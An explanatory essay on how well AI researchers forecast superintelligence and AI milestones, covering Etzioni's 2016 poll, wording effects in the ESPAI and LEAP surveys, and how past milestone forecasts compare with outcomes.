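# Can AI researchers judge how far away superintelligence is? Cognitive bias and the record of AI forecasts

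## What "beyond the foreseeable horizon" claimed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. Nobody has built one, and people who want to know when it might happen have mostly asked AI researchers, on the sensible assumption that those who build the systems know best what is still missing. But researchers also have to turn that knowledge into a date or a probability, and psychologists have found that people in many lines of work make systematic errors at this step, which they call cognitive biases. AI researchers may or may not be an exception. Enough of their forecasts from the past decade have now reached their predicted dates to allow some checking.

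In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled some of the most eminent AI researchers and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That conclusion assumes that researchers can predict AI progress some distance ahead, which the poll did not test.

### One question to 193 Fellows

Etzioni thought public alarm about AI went far beyond the evidence. He began a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology with Elon Musk's remark that with AI "we're summoning the demon" and a Newsweek headline about AI wiping people out. In 2016, he told the technology site GeekWire that the existential risk was "just way overblown" and that any such danger was hundreds of years away.

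He also distrusted the data on the other side. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, had polled 170 people about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning computers that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys use the same name for a stricter standard, but both standards are lower than superintelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) gives the median answers as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A group's median is its middle answer, so if three people say 2030, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2045. One person's median forecast is the date that they think the event is equally likely to come before or after.

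Walsh points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would likely attract people who think such machines are near. Etzioni suspected that mainstream researchers would be more cautious. The Philosophy and Theory of AI conference (PT-AI), whose participants were also polled, published a breakdown by group that modestly supports him. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees and 2050 among the most-cited authors. For a 90% chance, the gap narrowed to five years, with medians of 2065 and 2070.

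*Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, describes how Etzioni ran his own poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over a decade or more. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Respondents apparently picked one of four answers. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, and Walsh names Geoffrey Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them.

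| Answer | Period it covers | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | to March 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | March 2026 to March 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | after March 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | – | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the 67.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" to the 25% who had answered "never", and described the combined 92.5% as believing that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The horizon was 25 years because the last dated option on the form began there, and no Fellow had answered a question about how far ahead anyone could see.

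He also printed comments from the Fellows. *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, a summary of the article on the bioethics site BioEdge, includes some of them. One Fellow was doubtful, arguing that programmers can write single-purpose programs that rival people, but that the world does not come divided into single-purpose problems. Another wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." A third called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

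### The reply from one of the respondents

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was among those who had ticked "more than 25 years". He thinks AI may threaten humanity, but Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts think otherwise. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

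Their plainest objection is to the headline, because Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them in their own survey, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The objection is fair, although that survey result rests on 29 people, while Etzioni had heard from 80.

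They also denied that the two polls disagreed about dates, despite the opposite headlines, and the arithmetic supports them. The most-cited authors in the earlier poll gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machines and, in the PT-AI breakdown, a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Anyone who held both opinions in 2016 would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Bostrom might well have done so too, since he had written that the survey medians put too little probability on late dates.

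Dafoe and Russell objected most strongly to the use of 25 years as a limit on concern. They wrote that most experts might well place a catastrophe more than 25 years away and it would still be wrong to ignore it, and that by Etzioni's logic we should ignore climate change too. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Etzioni's headline, they added, could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". That claim also overreaches, because a Fellow who declines to tick "never" has not called superintelligent AI inevitable.

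In a short, gracious response on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting the Trump comparison and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that claims about AI risk need data, which his article had supplied. On their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not defend treating "more than 25 years" as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reported in a news note that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell had found the two sets of results similar. FHI listed Dafoe as a research associate, so the comparison was not neutral. Walsh was more cautious. He wrote that the surveys look alike if one matches Etzioni's question with the year to which Müller and Bostrom's respondents assigned a 90% probability, but he thought the question too ambiguous and the answers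 too coarse to support many conclusions.

The question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a probability. One Fellow might answer with the year by which superintelligence becomes more likely than not, and another with the year by which he would be nearly certain of it. The second Fellow could have ticked "more than 25 years" even if he believed there was an even chance by 2035.

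### Three claims in one phrase

"Beyond the foreseeable horizon" can mean that superintelligence is most likely far off, that the chance of it arriving early is negligible, or that researchers would see it coming in time to act. People switch between these meanings without noticing. Etzioni's 80 answers are much more relevant to some of them than to others.

**The median date is far off.** The poll is decent evidence for this. Seventy-four of 80 respondents chose none of the options that ended before 2041, so few can have thought superintelligence likely by then, however they understood the question. Walsh found similar views in an early 2017 survey of 200 authors from leading AI conferences. Their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, in Müller and Bostrom's sense, was 2061.

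**An early arrival has a negligible chance.** The poll provides almost no evidence on this claim. A researcher who gives superintelligence a 30% chance within 25 years and one who gives it 1% would both tick "more than 25 years", because both think it more likely to come later, if at all. Their answers would look identical, yet the difference between 30% and 1% is most of what anyone deciding whether to prepare could have learned from the poll. Among the actual respondents, Russell and the Fellow who wrote "Centuries most likely" presumably ticked the same box despite differing in this way.

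If each Fellow ticked the box containing his or her median forecast, the published percentages are consistent with an average probability, across all 80, of anywhere from about 4% to about 41% that superintelligence would arrive before 2041. The 6 who chose 10 to 25 years would have given at least 50%, and the 54 who chose a later date anything from zero up to 50%. The 20 who said "never" are counted as zero.

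Walsh's respondents did give probabilities, and their answers show that a forecast can have a late median and still leave a real chance of an early date. The AI authors among them gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2035, only 18 years ahead. Most people would not call a 10% chance negligible, though the figure for superintelligence would surely have been lower.

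**Researchers would see it coming.** Nobody asked the Fellows about this, but the word "horizon" most naturally suggests it. A forecaster's horizon is the period within which they claim they can tell whether an event will happen. Putting superintelligence beyond a 25-year horizon therefore means claiming to be able to forecast the next 25 years and predicting that it won't arrive in that time. A forecaster who can see only five years ahead can't tell whether it will arrive in year eight, but that is no reason to think it won't. "Beyond the foreseeable horizon" could mean either that forecasters have ruled out superintelligence for that period or that they can't see far enough ahead to tell.

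Etzioni later offered something like an argument for the claim. In another article for *MIT Technology Review*, he proposed warning signs, like canaries in a coal mine. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation). He thought a machine that passed the full test would come too late to serve as a warning.

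This is a better kind of claim than a bare date because people can watch for the signs. But it is reassuring only if the signs appear well before superintelligence, people agree that they have appeared, and the interval is long enough to respond. In the earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent put a 10% chance on superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and 75% within thirty; the most-cited authors said 5% and 50%. They thought the interval would probably be long, but did not rule out a very short one.

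### Scoring a forecast

If the two researchers in the example had written down 30% and 1%, anyone could score them in 2041. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If superintelligence has arrived by then, the first researcher scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98. If it has not, they score 0.09 and 0.0001. The second researcher's greater confidence therefore improves the score by only about 0.09 if it proves right, but worsens it by 0.49 if it proves wrong. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

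One outcome is little evidence of whether a 30% forecast was sensible. Over many questions, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30 should occur. The answer "more than 25 years" can't be checked this way because it has no probability attached. About all one can check is whether superintelligence arrived within a given period. The ten-year period ended in March 2026 without it, as all 80 respondents had expected.

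Forecasting tournaments have scored thousands of people in this way on questions about politics and economics. Superforecasters are forecasters with a measured record of high accuracy, roughly the top 2% in the original tournaments. They are generalists, and they earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had.

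### Dates that people gave in 2026

Surveys have improved since Etzioni's. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public recurring questions, which they answer with probabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its eighth wave, from April and May 2026. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a far more exact definition than Bostrom's. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

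The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

These figures are easy to misquote because the dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held both median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050. If that expert answered Etzioni's four-option question in 2026, with AGI in place of superintelligence, the answer could fall on either side of 25 years. The 2050 date is just under 25 years away, but including the chance of no AGI moves the point of even odds to the late 2050s.

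Some heads of companies that build AI models have forecast much nearer dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2025 that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In September 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported a similar forecast from Musk.

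Several more appeared in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted later dates less than three months before. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he had moved his own date forward. Patel also interviewed Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), and hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and a more sceptical researcher, Ege Erdil (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

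| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | AGI by the panel's definition | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
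| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Patel |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Patel |
| Elon Musk | AI surpasses people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Jin |

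Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and Christiano's figure also describes the current course. Lifland and colleagues expect an earlier step, the "superhuman AI researcher", in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. It concerns only AI research, so it belongs in neither the AGI column nor the superintelligence column.

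The differences in definition do not explain the gap. A system better than top experts at virtually everything would easily meet LEAP's ability threshold, so on ability alone the LEAP date should be the earlier one. The panel's other conditions (a product on sale, a ceiling on cost, and agreement among a majority of panellists) might add some years, but they are unlikely to add twenty. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the panel answered in spring and most of the near dates come from autumn, after months of fast progress. The rest looks like disagreement, which also exists within the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

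In conversation, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities, 20% and something over 50%, are not hugely far apart, and that either is high enough for the world to need a plan. They would still give different answers to a yes-or-no question with a 2029 cutoff, which a headline writer could report as a split between believers and sceptics.

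## How survey questions produce a date

Etzioni's Fellows ticked boxes, so nobody could turn their answers into probabilities. For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues for dates and probabilities, then merged the answers into one curve. The 2023 round gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that an event that sounds almost identical would happen by 2116. Both dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question, and to a lesser extent on how it processed the answers.

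### From three answers to a curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey round of 2,778 researchers. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question received 1,714 answers.

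AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version). Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

A respondent's answers give probabilities for only three years, so AI Impacts fits a curve to those three points to estimate the rest. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions as 5, 20 and 50 years. A respondent who gave those answers in 2023 would put the chance at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073.

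The curve comes from the gamma family, a standard choice in statistics for waiting times. It starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine it, a shape *k* and a scale *θ* in years, and the chance that the event happens at around time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*). If *F*(*t*) is the resulting probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, the computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

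(*F*(5) − 0.10)² + (*F*(20) − 0.50)² + (*F*(50) − 0.90)²

For this respondent, the best values are about *k* = 1.6 and *θ* = 15.5 years. The curve then gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 and 89.5% at 50, all very close to the stated answers. It also gives probabilities for years the respondent never mentioned, such as a 24% chance of HLMI within 10 years and 82% within 40.

AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 50%, 10% and 3% in 2043, the combined curve is at 21%. The headline date is the year the combined curve crosses 50%, which for HLMI was 2047.

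Simply averaging the dates doesn't work because respondents can type any number, however large, and very large answers pull up the mean. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For the question about occupations, the mean was 784,000 years.

### Every task, or every job

The later date, 2116, is for full automation of labour (FAOL), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same, and 774 people answered.

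Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job could be left over. HLMI should therefore arrive at the same time as FAOL or later, but researchers put HLMI 69 years before FAOL. The gap was also over sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

The raw medians from 2023, before any curve-fitting, show how far apart the answers were.

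| Question | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. An earlier version of their paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so the FAOL answers might include the risk of a war or some other collapse. This can't explain much of the gap, because lowering a 30% chance within 20 years to 2% would require respondents to think a major disruption more than 90% likely.

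Another suggestion is that respondents picture physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. That would be a misreading, since "every task" covers more than intellectual tasks and sets a very high bar, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. Respondents may also have read FAOL as the date when employers replace everyone, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

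The questions that came just before the FAOL question seem the most likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Confirming this would require asking about FAOL without the preceding questions.

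Readers rarely hear about the later FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. When Katja Grace announced the previous round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she said her own headline figure "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

### Asking for the year or asking for the chance

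The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions are two ways of asking about the same probability curve, but they produce very different answers. If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, it shouldn't matter whether AI Impacts supplies the 50% and asks for the number of years, or supplies the 20 years and asks for the probability. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years and the fixed-years group after 34.

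The worked example shows the same thing. That respondent's curve implied a 24% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 82% within 40. People asked directly for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years gave medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. Both groups were large and AI Impacts assigned people to them at random, so it is very unlikely that one group simply had more optimists.

The effect was already visible in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40. When they were asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%. The same pattern had appeared in trials on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers.

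Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The year 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

Combining the two wording choices multiplies the effect. In 2016, people who answered fixed-years questions put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference.

### What the statistics add

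A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. The worked example was an easy case, but Adamczewski found that about 15% of the fits were extremely poor, usually because the curve matched two points well but not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) of an event within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98% (several thousand to 1).

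He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that go through all three points exactly, and also tried other standard families of curves. The combined forecast hardly moved, possibly because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why. The curve-fitting is therefore a poor reason to distrust the 2047 date.

The averaging method makes a bigger difference. One can take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. For the three people at 50%, 10% and 3%, the mean is 21% and the median is 10%. In the survey, most respondents gave early full automation a very low chance and a minority gave it a high one. That minority raises the mean but has little effect on the median, so the median curve starts lower. In later decades, the respondents who still give full automation a low chance lower the mean, and the median curve rises above the mean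 curve.

Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, reasoning that they are two wordings of one question. The table shows when the combined curve reaches each probability.

| Answers used | Averaging | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

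(His calculation puts the FAOL midpoint at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 2023 survey can therefore support a headline of a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048. Adamczewski weakly prefers the second. He has moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. A reasonable argument for the mean is that a reader with no idea which experts to trust might well give each of them equal weight.

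He is much surer that any summary should show how widely researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The published graphs include a narrow band around the curve that shows only how precisely the survey has measured the average. The band narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as ever, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

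### What changed between surveys

Since the wording has such a large effect, the safest comparisons are between rounds that used the same wording. The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year later, it dropped by 13 years to 2047. Over the same period, the FAOL date dropped by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

ChatGPT appeared between those two rounds, but AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, which might have brought in people with different views. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities version, the change was statistically significant for both HLMI and FAOL. Even the fixed-years group, which tends to give later dates, forecast 34 years, down from 37 in the combined 2022 forecast.

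But the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027. Respondents also estimated when AI could do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. It would be strange for new evidence to bring HLMI 13 years closer while barely changing the dates for the tasks along the way. Perhaps researchers changed their minds about the hardest remaining steps. Or perhaps they were more impressed by AI in general, and this affected their answers about "every task" more than their answers about laundry.

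AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### A share of panellists reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, does not use the HLMI and FAOL questions, but it also had a wording problem in November 2025. Respondents had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

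The experts had instead predicted a vote share. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Bouchard argues that if an election model forecasts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is certainly not 55%. Similarly, a respondent who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" will write 30% however confident they are in that figure.

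The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far the reported probability could differ from an expert's actual belief. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects about 86% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and about 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or roughly 35%. Since the institute scores answers by squared error, 35% is her best answer, and the report would have presented her as believing in a 35% chance of rapid progress. Under a rule based on the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

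Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. A footnote in the report described the question in yet another way, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. If the survey's writers could mix these up, titotal reasoned, so could the respondents.

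One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. By early December, after an exchange with titotal, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. The institute did not concede that the question was bad. If people still disagree in 2030 about whether rapid progress happened, nobody can score a forecast of it, but it will still be possible to count the panelists' votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error did not overturn them.

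The correction makes the report accurate, but the 23% is still hard to use because some respondents probably gave a vote share and others a probability. titotal's remedy was to ask people directly how likely each scenario is, and to add separate questions about the panel that can be scored. The panel's more recent AGI forecast is less affected by this problem because it is based on the probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists. An expert who trusts the panel to recognise AGI can give almost the same probability for that as for AGI itself.

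The correction does not address Bouchard's original complaint, which was that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress. In that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers. Respondents who expected less had to choose "slow" anyway, and a scale that starts so high might pull their other answers upwards. The author who replied said that "best matching" covers such people, and that some respondents had thought the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. One version of the question is not enough to settle this. Bouchard's worry has a precedent, though. In an earlier survey by the same institute, switching from percentages to odds with examples cut the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

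### Whether researchers have a date in mind

If a small change of wording can move the answer by decades, perhaps there is no underlying belief for the surveys to measure. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on the date "undefined or unstable". He combines the answers anyway because he thinks the results would otherwise be useless.

The date a survey produces can depend on how the question is asked. Etzioni used a cutoff of 25 years. In 2023, researchers who answered the fixed-probabilities version put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those who answered the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. The FAOL answers were far beyond 25 years. A journalist could have cited the same survey to report that experts expect full automation within Etzioni's cutoff or after it. Estimates of an early arrival also depended on the question, with a median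 probability within ten years of 10% for HLMI and zero for FAOL.

These differences are between groups, not between one person's answers, but the groups were random halves of one population, so many of the people in one half would presumably have answered differently in the other. There is also a contradiction within a single group. In 2016, respondents who had named an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable gave it a median of 100 years, and then gave a median of 90 years for all occupations. If everyone had been consistent, the second median could not have been lower than the first.

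The answers may still carry information. If they were only noise, changing the question's format should scramble the order in which researchers expect things to happen. The 2016 medians allow a test of this, because half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
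| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% |
| An occupation among the last to go | 100 | 0% |

The order is identical in both columns, even though the change of format moved every date. Researchers clearly had some shared sense of which jobs would be harder to automate, but they could all be making the same mistake. Both columns put "every task" ahead of "AI researcher", which is impossible if AI research consists of tasks.

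Surveys are good evidence of which way opinion is moving when it moves a lot. Between 2022 and 2023 the dates for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations moved earlier, which is hard to attribute to wording because the wording had stayed the same. Surveys are much less reliable for smaller shifts. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so whether researchers seemed to have become more or less optimistic depended on which date was used.

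## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

The wording of a survey question can shift the forecast date by decades. But many of the dates that forecasters have given since 2016 have now passed, so we can compare their forecasts with what happened. AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected, above all in mathematics. Some forecasts gave dates that were too early, and most of these were about jobs or AI that surpasses people at everything.

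### Ten years after the AAAI poll

None of the 80 Fellows who answered Etzioni's question expected superintelligence within ten years, and by March 2026 they had all been right. This was an easy test, because anyone who put the chance of superintelligence in that period below 50% could pass it.

The next of the four answers that AI Impacts lists is "10-25 years", a period that runs until March 2041. Until then nobody can say whether the six Fellows who chose it or the 74 who didn't had the better judgement. The answer "never", which 20 Fellows gave, can be disproved but not confirmed. Checking researchers' judgement sooner means looking at forecasts of smaller steps.

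### Thirty-two milestones

In the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the researchers' median dates with what AI had done by then.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | Achieved |
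|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a history essay for a high-school class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 researchers did well. Alexander counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. (His table seems to show seven or eight that they expected too early, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts, but the balance is still fairly even.) They were badly surprised only once. They had been 90% sure that AI would have mastered the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

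The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones arrived before their median forecast date, and none arrived on time or late. Three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts sent out the survey, including the poker victory, which respondents expected in 2027. Alexander's judges thought that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, achieved five more, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

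The nine-to-nil count exaggerates the bias, though. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in 2023 Alexander could identify forecasts that were too late but not yet any that were too early. A more worrying result is that the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the milestones had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Researchers nonetheless agree closely with one another about which jobs will be harder to automate.

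Alexander doubts that the 2016 group had any special insight. He suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever someone asks. He cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If he is right, a researcher who calls every moderately hard problem "six years away" will look brilliant when one is solved six years later, but foolish if someone asks again just before the solution arrives.

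His data partly support this. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved by three years between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved by six if researchers always said the milestone was the same number of years away, and not at all if they always gave the same date. The 2016 answers also look suspiciously round, with 15 of the 32 medians falling in 2026, exactly ten years ahead.

### Tests and an Olympiad medal

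Survey respondents have little reason to think hard about a date, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) offered incentives for accuracy and persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions they forecast had answers by mid-2025.

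Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. Another question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

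| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
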